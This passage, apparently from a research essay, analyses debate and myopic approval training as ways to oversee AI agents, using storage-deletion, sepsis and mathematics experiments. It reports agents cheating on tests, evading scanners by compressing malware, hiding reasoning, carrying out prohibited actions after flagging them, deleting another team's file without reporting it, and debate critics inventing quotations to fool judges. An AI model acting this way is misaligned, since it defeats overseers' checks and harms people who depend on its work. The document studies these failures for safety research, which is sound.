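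In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a legal limit. The agent may already know the limit and be asking because the request looks conscientious. Byrnes sees no way for a judge to check this without reading the agent's mind. In a debate, an opponent with the same knowledge as the agent could win by stating the limit and citing a source, so the opponent's failure to do so would be some evidence that the agent doesn't know it.

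### When the judge imagines the wrong future

A judge who looks ahead can be wrong about where an action will lead. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection to myopic training in 2020. Filan recalled Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The judge reads the first paragraph and approves it because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda for AI. The judge has then rewarded the first step of a long-term scheme, even though the training was myopic.

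Filan argued that a judge may approve a step in a dishonest scheme when it knows enough to foresee the payoff but not enough to foresee the dishonest means. A judge that can't foresee the payoff gives the step no special approval, and a judge that foresees both the payoff and the means gives it a low verdict. Lindner agreed but thought such cases would be uncommon, because anyone who could predict a scheme's result would usually notice the scheme too. Filan's counterexample was an agent that sets up a company and gives it a target. A judge can predict that the company will hit its target without knowing how.

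In one such case, from the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used the clue without anyone intending it to. The training was still myopic, but basing approval on results had brought the later reward forward to the first step.

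They therefore rank methods of approval by how much they depend on what really happens. In the safest method, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A slightly less safe method is to ask whether the action will help the agent, without watching what the agent does next. The remaining methods, in order, use forecasts by a more powerful predictor, trials in a simulator, and the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

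Debate is closest to using a more powerful predictor, because the debaters know more than the judge. Farquhar and colleagues warn about predictors that have no incentive to explain their predictions. In a prediction market on the loan decisions, a trader who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high reward without saying why. A critic in a debate has an incentive to explain, because it can win by pointing out the hidden clue.

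However, debate also makes the judge more likely to see the payoff. A judge working alone might miss the point of a strange preparatory step and give it a low verdict. In a debate, the side defending the step will explain that it leads to an excellent result and leave out anything unpleasant about how. If the critic doesn't know the means either, the judge knows the result but not how the agent will achieve it, which is the intermediate knowledge Filan described. This risk comes with using debate to keep myopic training from discouraging useful preparations, such as the access logs.

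### Are separate debates independent games?

Irving and colleagues argue that, in their method, debates about separate actions stay independent even if debaters learn from earlier ones. Each debate is a zero-sum game, so a debater can do at least as well by playing each one separately.

If the debaters can't affect which questions come up, no arrangement across debates can benefit both of them. Suppose Alice offers to lose today's debate if Bob loses a more valuable one tomorrow. Whatever the deal adds to Alice's total comes out of Bob's, so Bob should refuse.

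But when the debates are about actions, the action that Alice proposes today affects what she and Bob will argue about tomorrow. Suppose the verdicts on the two kinds of tests are Alice's chances of winning each debate, and the agent carries out her proposal whether she wins or not, as it can when the verdict is only a reward. Honest tests give her an average of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 wins, and easy tests give her 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. She therefore wins 0.1 fewer debates on average if she plays each one separately. The games are still zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains, but she can propose easy tests without his agreement.

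Game theorists call this a stochastic game, meaning that the players' moves help determine which game they play next. The independence argument fails for such games, at least when the debaters care about their total reward across debates. It holds again if developers train each debater only on its current debate, because neither side then gains anything by steering towards a favourable question. For an agent's actions, the zero-sum rule therefore isn't enough, and independence has to come from myopic training. Developers would need to train the debaters myopically as well as the agent, especially in designs where the debaters propose the actions.

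Even then, one debate can affect the evidence in the next. Suppose the agent working on the cloud bill deletes some old files, including the job schedule that shows a quarterly job using the idle volume. When it later proposes deleting the volume, the critic has nothing to quote and the judge approves. Training on the sum would reinforce deleting the files whenever this led to approval. Myopic training wouldn't, but the company would still lose its records if the agent deleted the schedule for some innocent reason.

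### How common is cheating now?

Shah wrote in early 2025 that there was little serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind, and that developers therefore probably shouldn't use MONA yet. The paper gave similar advice, recommending better monitoring for the systems of the time.

Cheating is now common in tests of many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, and it cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates vary too much between models for an overall average to mean much. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Rates are higher on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, where, according to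 IT Brew, only one model was below 39% and Grok reached 78%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same problem in tests of hacking skills. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. Its figures are probably too low, because the automated monitor that read the records may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and carrying them out anyway.

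Shah's remark about how rare reward hacking was is therefore out of date. It is less clear whether his advice is out of date too, because these rates don't separate multi-step hacks from single bad actions, and MONA helps only with multi-step hacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan case that closely resembles the storage example. An agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Because the deletion was a single action, myopic training would have reinforced it as readily as ordinary training if the judge had approved it. The agent needed a critic who could find out who was using the file.

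The better evidence for myopic training concerns monitors. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, told IT Brew that models may be learning during training to evade the systems that watch them, because evasion is the most efficient way to get reward. This happened in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that makes money by emailing malicious software while a scanner checks everything it sends. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Under MONA, the agent would earn nothing for compressing the file unless the overseer saw some reason to prefer it compressed. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers who use a monitor's output as reward not to credit earlier actions with later rewards across the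 whole task, unless they are willing to tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning.

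## What the judge can know about the environment

The judge needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues explain why with the example of a coin flip. A judge who never saw the coin can't learn whether it landed heads from the debaters' arguments, however long they argue. When the question is about an agent's action, the hidden facts concern the environment, such as a company's disks, schedules and logs, and what will happen to them next. The debaters, who want to win, choose which small part of this the judge sees.

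### What a debater can show

A debater often doesn't need to show the judge any evidence. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people debate whether a photograph the judge can't see contains a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing a pixel there. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can assume that Alice is right. The honest player usually won, though these were informal games.

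A line of the job schedule can do the work of a pixel. If one debater says that no scheduled job uses the idle storage volume, the other can fetch the line about the quarterly job. But this works only for facts that somebody can still look up, and an approval question can depend on other kinds:

| | In the storage example | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| A debater can show it | The job schedule, the list of files on the volume, the date of the last backup | Check the quoted line |
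| Only the agent saw it | A warning that appeared briefly on a screen nobody recorded, or the agent's own reason for picking this volume | Decide whether to believe the agent's account |
| Nobody can observe it yet | Whether the next restore will fail, or whether an auditor will ask for the records in June | Compare forecasts |

Developers can move some facts up the table. If they record every screen the agent sees, a debater can quote the warning. If they run the restore job on a copy of the company's systems with the volume missing, a debater can show the result instead of forecasting it. Neither step helps with the auditor. The judge can also see only a limited amount of evidence. In the debate experiment on treating sepsis, it sees only 6 of the 44 facts about a patient.

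### When the agent knows more than the judge

A judge who has read every file the agent read may still not know what the agent concluded from them. The *informed oversight problem* is how to reward an action accurately when the agent knows something about it that the judge doesn't. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, this can happen even if the judge is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thought of something the judge didn't. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku with many possible solutions and submits only ten of the squares. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's ten squares are part of a valid one.

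The Sudoku is easy to deal with because the agent can show the rest of its grid. Showing that something has no hidden flaw is much harder. Suppose the agent moves the company's records to an encrypted archive and chooses a password of 40 random-looking characters. It might have generated the password by putting a short phrase through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who knew the phrase could then open the archive. A person with the phrase can prove in a second that the password is bad, but there is no short proof that such a phrase doesn't exist. Arbital describes the same difficulty with pictures of cats that may contain a secret message. A judge who can't tell which pictures contain one has to give them all the same score.

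In debate, an opponent that knows what the agent knows searches for flaws. A copy of the agent is the natural choice, because it recognises the same patterns, including ones nobody has written down.

The copy has the agent's text, but may still lack whatever the agent worked out without writing it down, such as the phrase behind the password. It could ask itself which phrase it would have picked, but language models choose their words partly at random, so it might pick a different one. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's *activations* from earlier turns. These are the numbers inside the network as it computes. They expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." For an agent, developers would also have to save the activations from the moment it chose the action. Even then, a critic that knows the agent's secret needs evidence to show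 the judge. It could show the phrase behind the password, but it might have no evidence for a vaguer suspicion.

The agent's written reasoning is easier to obtain, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is becoming less reliable as evidence. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting things from their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. But a critic that finds nothing suspicious in the agent's reasoning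 learns less from this than it would have with an older model.

Developers could instead reward the agent for volunteering facts that count against its own proposals. A comment on Arbital's page warns that an agent that also picks the action would then pick actions with many flaws to disclose. Using a separate critic avoids this problem if the critic can't influence what the agent proposes.

### When the evidence itself is false

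A quoted line is true only if it matches the record and the record matches the world. Developers can guarantee that the quote matches the record by having the program that runs the debate fetch the line. Ensuring that the record matches the world is harder if the agent can change the record.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a mild version of this. An agent runs commands in a terminal, and a human evaluator sees only the log of their output. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a sign of success, training can teach the agent to hide its errors, so that the evaluator systematically overestimates how well it did. The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*. If the evaluator is too suspicious of logs with little output, the agent learns to print long, detailed ones even though the evaluator would rather not read them, which the paper calls *overjustification*. An opposing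 debater could help with the hidden errors by running the command again and quoting the full output. It is less clear that debate would help with the long logs, since a debater who expects a suspicious judge has the same reason to over-explain.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example of compromised evidence. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It controls many mechanisms that nobody else fully understands, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People look at the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the series whose footage looks best to them. When the footage seems to show the diamond safe on its pedestal, they can't tell whether the AI has stopped a robber, replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

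More cameras would help, especially if they watched each other. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might find a way around them all. They also think it would be a bad sign if people needed more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Developers would rather ask the AI. It predicted the false footage correctly, so something inside it must represent the fact that the camera is showing the wrong thing. They could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using cases where people know the answer. But this could produce either a reporter that puts the AI's internal information into words or one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both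 answer correctly on every training case that people judged correctly. If people made any mistakes, the second reporter fits the training data better because it repeats them.

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts creates a similar pressure. Suppose a critic knows that the diamond is gone and says that the camera is showing a recording, and the defender points to the footage. If the critic has no other evidence, the judge will probably believe the footage, and the critic learns that this kind of objection loses. But if the vault's maintenance log shows that a panel slid in front of the lens at 2 a.m., the critic can quote that line and win. Debate therefore can't replace independent sensors, but it makes each one more useful, because a debater has a reason to look for the one that contradicts the others.

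Something similar could happen in the storage example without any plan to deceive. Early in the task, the agent labels 40 volumes "unused" to keep track of them. Two hundred actions later, a debater accurately quotes the label as evidence that the idle volume is safe to delete, but the label is wrong. The critic can answer with the log entry showing that the agent wrote the label itself, as long as the agent can't edit that log.

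### Before the action, just after it, or at the end

The judge has more evidence if it sees the immediate result of each action before scoring it, which Shah recommended for agents that use a computer. In his restaurant-booking example, the next screen would be full of starters and desserts, so even an inattentive overseer would probably notice that clicking "Menu" was a mistake. Another participant in the discussion suggested also letting the overseer undo the click.

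This catches errors that show up at once, but the restore job wouldn't fail until days after the storage volume was deleted. The screen right after the deletion would show only a lower bill, which gives the judge a reason to approve.

The longer the judge waits, the more chance the action has had to change the evidence or the judge. Christiano gave a small example in a discussion of approval-directed agents. Suppose action X, which might be sending the judge a flattering report, raises all of the judge's ratings by 0.2. Whatever the judge's mood, though, a rival action Y gets 0.1 more than X. With some invented starting values:

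| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent doesn't do X | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If the agent does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that tries each action and remembers its score gets 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it learns to do X. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, because the extra 0.2 is part of the verdict on X itself. Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, compares ratings within a row and prefers Y in both rows, so he does Y. To train an agent like him, the judge has to rate actions the agent didn't take, or at least rate X and Y in the same state of mind.

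Having the same judge rate both actions doesn't protect against an action that changes which one the judge prefers. Suppose action X would take control of the judge, who would then rate X at 1 and the alternative, Y, at 0. An independent judge would rate X at 0.1 and Y at 0.8. The agent, Arthur, has to guess which judge he will face, and that depends on what he does. If he thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that he will do X, then X has the higher expected rating and he does it, so his expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano thought the main protections were to keep actions too small to contain a whole attack, and to define approval as the rating the judge would give if the action never happened.

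*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turns the idea of rating an action in advance into a training method. The agent's policy picks two actions independently, and a supervisor rates the first before the program carries out the second. An action that tampers with the ratings can distort later ones, but those ratings will be about other actions, picked without regard to whether any tampering took place. Training therefore doesn't tend to make tampering more common. The method would work with debate, since two debaters can argue about an action that the agent never takes. But it rules out showing the judge the next screen, so developers who use it to avoid tampering lose Shah's protection against careless mistakes. That may be a good trade for an agent that can edit the company's logs, though it seems like a bad one for the restaurant agent.

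### Condensing a run for the judge

A judge who waits until the end has a different problem, because a run can contain hundreds of screens. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a way of condensing them with a system called Behavior Judge. Several agents attempt the same task, and a model picks the best attempt without any debate.

The judge reads a *behavior narrative* of each attempt. For every action, another model compares the screen before the action with the screen three seconds after it, in case the page is slow, and describes what changed. For a click, this model also gets a marker showing where the agent clicked and a close-up of the result. The judge receives the descriptions with the first and last screenshots, and chooses among all the attempts at once.

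On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time with a single attempt and 69.9% of the time when Behavior Judge chose from ten attempts. With five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 72.6%, about the same as for people. These models are no longer the strongest, so the comparison between the judge's input formats is more interesting than the totals. With attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the success rate was 60.2% when the judge chose from narratives, 56.0% from screenshots alone, and 55.0% from short summaries of each run. The test was somewhat unfair to screenshots, because limits on input length meant the judge saw only five per attempt.

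In 159 tasks, some of GPT-5's attempts succeeded and others failed, so the judge's choice mattered. Behavior Judge picked a successful attempt 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's automatic checks, which accept only one predefined solution. When people reviewed the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 92.8%. Of the 12 remaining errors, eight began with a wrong narrative. In a photo-editing task, for instance, the agent set the vibrancy to −17 and the narrator missed the minus sign. In the other four, the agent made changes by writing code, then failed to notice them and overwrote them by clicking through menus. The judge preferred the long, sensible-sounding narrative of this clicking to the very short narrative of a successful attempt that did everything in one piece of code.

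The narratives also deliberately include only the changes relevant to the task. This makes sense for picking the attempt that best did what the user asked, but it is risky for deciding whether to approve an agent's behaviour, because a side effect is a change the task didn't call for. If the task is to cut the cloud bill, a narrator might report that the agent deleted an idle volume and saved $40, but omit the folder name "quarterly-restore" visible on the same screen. A critic with access to the original screenshots could add the name back. Developers who used the judge's choice as reward would also train the agent to act in ways that produce a good narrative, much like the agent that learned to print long logs.

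Behavior Judge needs several attempts from an identical starting point. A virtual machine can provide that, but a live system can't, because an action such as deleting the company's real volume can't be undone and tried again. Separate virtual machines also interfere with each other if they share an email account or a cloud drive. The method is therefore better suited to rehearsing a task on copies, or to training.

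### Checking a forecast

A judge who decides before the agent acts has to rely on forecasts, which can cover many steps. Suppose one debater, Bob, says that the company's database will be missing records after the volume is gone and the next 1,024 scheduled jobs have run. The other, Alice, says that the database will be complete. The judge can't follow all 1,024 jobs to check who is right.

Irving and colleagues give a method for settling this kind of dispute. Alice states what the database will look like at the end and also halfway through, after job 512. If her final claim is false, either her halfway claim is also false or the remaining jobs would not turn the halfway state into the final state she describes. Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then describes the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single job. The judge checks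 what that one job does. A million jobs would take 20 rounds. If all of Alice's claims are true, Bob loses whichever halves he chooses.

The method depends on each job having only one possible result. If several are possible, Alice can forecast whichever one helps her case. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that somebody will need a file from the volume, and Alice presents a 100-day forecast in which nobody does. Each quiet day is plausible, since nine days in ten are quiet, so Bob can't point to one that is wrong. But the chance of 100 quiet days in a row is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

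Bob could reply with his own forecast, in which someone needs a file on day 12. This shows that a single plausible forecast can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a typical forecast. Fixing all the random events in advance would make the simulation deterministic again. Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play that version, particularly in a chaotic environment, and left the problem open.

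Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solved a version of this problem. Their debates are *doubly efficient* because neither the judge nor the honest debater needs much computing power, even if the dishonest debater has an unlimited amount. They describe a task as written instructions that take $T$ steps to follow. Some steps consult an *oracle*, which can be a person's judgement, a search result, a sensor or a reply from another program.

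If the oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, Alice writes out all $T$ steps, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of oracle replies the judge has to check stays the same however large $T$ is. If the replies involve chance, each step works like this:

1. Alice states the probability of a "yes", such as 10% for somebody needing a file that day.
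2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without knowing the other's. The program adds them and keeps the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most 0.1, the simulated answer is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the 10%. The judge then samples that step many times, and Alice wins if her figure was close enough.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last step of the simulation decides the debate. The sum in step 2 is random if either number is random, so Alice can no longer choose how random events turn out. To get 100 quiet days reliably, she would have to state probabilities that are too low, and Bob could dispute one of them.

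Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins such a debate at least 60% of the time, whatever the other side does. This is enough because developers can repeat the debate and take the majority result. With 101 independent debates, the honest side would win the majority about 98% of the time.

The proof assumes that small errors in the oracle's probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability changes by at most $\delta$, the chance that the final answer is "yes" must change by less than $K\delta$, and the number of samples the judge needs grows with $K^2$. $K$ is small when the computation averages people's answers, but it can be huge when the computation checks whether an odd number of people said yes, since changing one person's answer reverses the result.

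Many questions about safety are closer to the second kind. Suppose the question is whether any of 1,000 steps will go wrong. The answer is certainly no if each step has no chance of going wrong, but yes 63% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. A change of 0.001 at each step therefore changes the probability of a yes by 0.63, so $K$ must be more than 630. The method saves the judge work only when $K$ is well below the square root of $T$, which here is about 32. It could therefore help to forecast next year's average bill, but would be little use for predicting whether anyone will ever need the volume. Even in an easy case, where $K$ is 1, a disputed step needs tens of millions of samples with the constants in the published protocol, although proofs like this seldom aim for small constants.

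The other assumptions are also hard to meet for an agent. The debaters must be able to predict the oracle accurately, because Bob has to know the true probabilities to recognise a false one. It must be possible for a person with unlimited patience to check the whole record. The judge must also be able to sample the disputed step repeatedly, which only requires asking more people when the oracle is human opinion. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice says that a person has a 75% chance of finding a certain study flawed, and a group of raters can test her figure. But to test a claim about what will happen on the company's network next Tuesday, the judge would need to run that day many times, which only a good simulator makes possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions, as it would be if the agent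 had tampered with a sensor.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that debate may be unrealistic because it requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They proved that a single system can convince an efficient judge without an opponent when the task is *robust*, meaning that the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies are wrong. The judge can then check a few replies at random. This can't work for every task, because the judge has to check every reply when the answer depends on all of them.

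Deleting a storage volume is not a robust decision, because a single dependency can make it wrong. If one of 1,000 scheduled jobs needs the volume, a judge who checks 50 jobs at random has a 95% chance of missing the one that matters. An opposing debater who has read the schedule can identify that job in one line.

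## Experiments that use debate verdicts as reward

Kokotajlo's main objection to training an agent on debate verdicts was that its actions would look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. He suggested two possible solutions. Judges might become hard to fool above some level of ability, or they could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improve as the agent does.

Shah replied that it depends on the kind of failure. The agent in Kokotajlo's sketch was less capable than a person, and Shah saw no reason to expect such an agent to outwit its judge. He said careless verdicts, as in his restaurant example, would make the agent somewhat inefficient but not useless. He took no position on whether it would be as good as an agent trained on results.

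Biddulph thought the approach depends on the human rater and the debaters together being hard enough to fool that their verdicts remain useful. He considered this assumption fairly safe for agents that are not yet superhuman and reason for less than a million tokens. Beyond that, a rater might become so confused that approval is unrelated to finishing the task. But he thought people are clearly easier to fool about the result of weeks of work than about a single step, so approving steps would still be better than rewarding results.

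Kokotajlo also asked why AI companies weren't already using the method if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but didn't think companies were competent enough for their failure to use an idea to count heavily against it. Another participant asked why anyone would train an agent this way when the judge could choose the actions itself. Training on a judge's verdicts is worthwhile only if the agent ends up better at the task than the judge.

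An experiment to test the objection therefore needs a measure of success that the judge doesn't control. Experiments so far have used measures from hospital records, mathematics, programming and puzzles.

### Treating sepsis

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, ran an early direct test on sequences of decisions. They used debate and the hospital records of 18,585 patients to train a policy for treating sepsis, an infection severe enough to make organs fail. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible treatments. The average record covers 13 decisions.

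They first trained a baseline policy without debate. Its reward was 15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died, with smaller amounts along the way for signs that the organs were recovering or failing. They then trained a second policy, whose choices had to compete with the baseline's:

1. The new policy picks a treatment, and the baseline picks one for the same patient at the same moment.
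2. Two debaters, one for each treatment, take turns revealing facts about the patient, such as heart rate or age. They reveal three each, out of 44.
3. The judge, a small neural network, sees only those six facts and scores both treatments.
4. The debate reward is 5 if the new policy's treatment scores higher and −5 if it scores lower. It is 0 for a tie, which happened only when both policies chose the same treatment.

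The program mixes this debate reward, $r^d$, with the reward from the environment, $r^e$:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r^e_t + \lambda\, r^d_t.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's approval counts. The policy maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so the training is not myopic.

$\lambda$ sets how much winning debates counts relative to keeping patients alive. At $\lambda = 0.5$, winning a debate instead of losing it adds 5 points, and a patient surviving instead of dying adds 15. If we ignore discounting and the smaller rewards, winning three debates instead of losing them counts as much as a patient's survival. The number of debates is nine at $\lambda = 0.25$ and one at $\lambda = 0.75$. A policy that makes 13 decisions per patient could therefore score well by pleasing the judge while treating patients badly, as Kokotajlo feared.

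Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between approval and estimated survival, and they advise developers to choose $\lambda$ carefully, but the loss in estimated survival was small. Even a policy trained on debate rewards alone remained competitive with the others, and the judge strongly preferred its treatments to the baseline's. The new policies often chose different treatments from the baseline, agreeing with it 49% of the time when $\lambda$ was 0.25 and 35% of the time when it was 1.

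This good result is probably due mainly to the judge's preferences. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that an ideal judge always prefers what the clinician did, and they trained the judge on pairs that matched each real treatment with a random alternative. To win this judge's approval, a policy had to treat patients roughly as the doctors did, and only slightly more than 6% of those doctors' patients died. A judge with worse preferences would presumably have produced a worse policy.

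### Evidence that survives an opponent

The same experiment also tested how well the judge could decide from only six facts. It picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time when the facts were random, and nearly 90% of the time when a trained debater selected them. The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the debater in this test was arguing for the clinician's treatment and had no opponent. An equally skilled debater on the other side might have been just as convincing.

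Sukovic and Radanovic tested this by training attackers to persuade the judge of the wrong treatment. When an attacker faced a lone arguer, which had learned to find convincing facts without an opponent, the judge's accuracy fell to 38%, worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when other attackers faced debaters that had trained against an opponent. Turn order doesn't explain the gap. The lone arguer had to reveal its three facts before the attacker replied, while the debaters took turns with theirs, but a version of the lone arguer that took turns did even worse.

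This is the experiment's most useful result for designing debates. Both kinds of arguer looked equally good when nobody opposed them, so an audit that measured only the judge's accuracy under those conditions would have missed the difference between them.

Hiding most of the facts from the judge hurt the policies surprisingly little. The policies Sukovic and Radanovic trained with a judge that could see all 44 facts agreed with clinicians about as often as those trained through debate. Estimated survival was somewhat better with the fully informed judge, by a margin that seemed to grow with $\lambda$.

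All of these survival figures are estimates, because no patient was treated under the new policies. Sukovic and Radanovic reweighted the outcomes of past patients by how likely each policy was to have made the same choices as the doctors. The test set had about 2,800 patients, of whom around 170 would have died at the average death rate. With 13 decisions per patient and 25 options for each decision, few of them will have received exactly what a new policy would have prescribed.

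The study tested actions in sequence, but not in an environment that responded to the agent. The debaters could select facts but not invent them, and the policy could not alter a patient's chart or influence the judge. An agent with access to a company's computers might be able to invent facts, alter records and influence the judge.

### Training a language model against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The weaker model judged finished answers rather than an agent's actions. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the model began to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

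They compared a judge who read only the solution with one who also read a critic's objection. A third version ignored the judge and rewarded the model whenever its final answer was correct, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect reward. The accuracies are for problems the model had not trained on:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, at its best | 72.6% |
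| Model trained on verdicts after a critique, at its best | 74.7% |
| Model trained on the correct answers, at its best | 77.3% |

The model started slightly below the judge's level and ended well above it, even without a critic. This shows why the judge shouldn't do the task itself, at least in mathematics, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 45% of the gap between training on verdicts alone and training on correct answers. The gain is modest and comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on correct answers. After the peak, accuracy declined as training continued without the critic but levelled off with it. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important result. That seems right, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see the peak and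 so can't know when to stop.

They also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The correlation fell steadily in the runs without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one. In this setting, Kokotajlo's objection was correct about a judge working alone, and debate substantially reduced the problem.

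One of their side experiments suggests why models learn to fool a judge so easily. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model learned to fool the judge faster, and what it learned also worked on new problems. Its mathematical skill didn't transfer as well from so few examples. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while the mathematics differs. The same probably applies to agents. A way of describing deletions that reassures the judge should also work for payments, but knowing which disks are safe to delete doesn't help an agent decide which invoices to pay.

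Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With a critic, this judge was much less accurate than the normal judge. Letting the solver answer the critic raised its accuracy nearly to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The extra turn had not helped the normal judge, which suggests that longer debates help mainly when the judge is weak.

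In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes it revealed in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

The researchers also asked the solver to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs without a critic, and the solver eventually fooled the judge more badly. But the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this is only weak evidence against giving each step its own verdict and reward.

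### The critic learns to fool the judge too

The critic in these debates is also rewarded for winning, and it learned its own way to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer because the judge favoured long ones. The critic soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable error. With the weakened judge, it regularly invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

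They are not very concerned about how the critic behaves because they plan to discard the critic after training. They compare it to an attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth of the case, so a solution must be very convincing to survive. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the solver improves.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment that had a more extreme result. A smaller Qwen model got better at solving mathematics problems, while the critic got better at winning with spurious objections. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

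A model can learn from a judge who is increasingly wrong, because training compares each verdict with the average. Suppose the judge normally gives correct solutions 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5, and a dishonest critic lowers these scores to 0.3 and 0.1. If half of the solutions are correct, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.2. A correct solution is still above the average, by 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the model still learns to prefer correct solutions, but more slowly. An overly lenient judge did little harm to a web agent for the same reason. Learning stops only if the critic wins every time, because then all the verdicts are the same.

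This defence works only for verdicts used as reward. If the verdict decides whether an action goes ahead, a judge who gives correct proposals a score of 0.3 will block most of them. Buhl and colleagues want debates to continue after training, so they can't ignore how the critic wins.

### When a critic makes verdicts more accurate

Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 study did not train any models, and it too used finished answers. It tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly, which must be true before it makes sense to train on those labels. Stronger models attempted 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the judge had to say whether each answer was right. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

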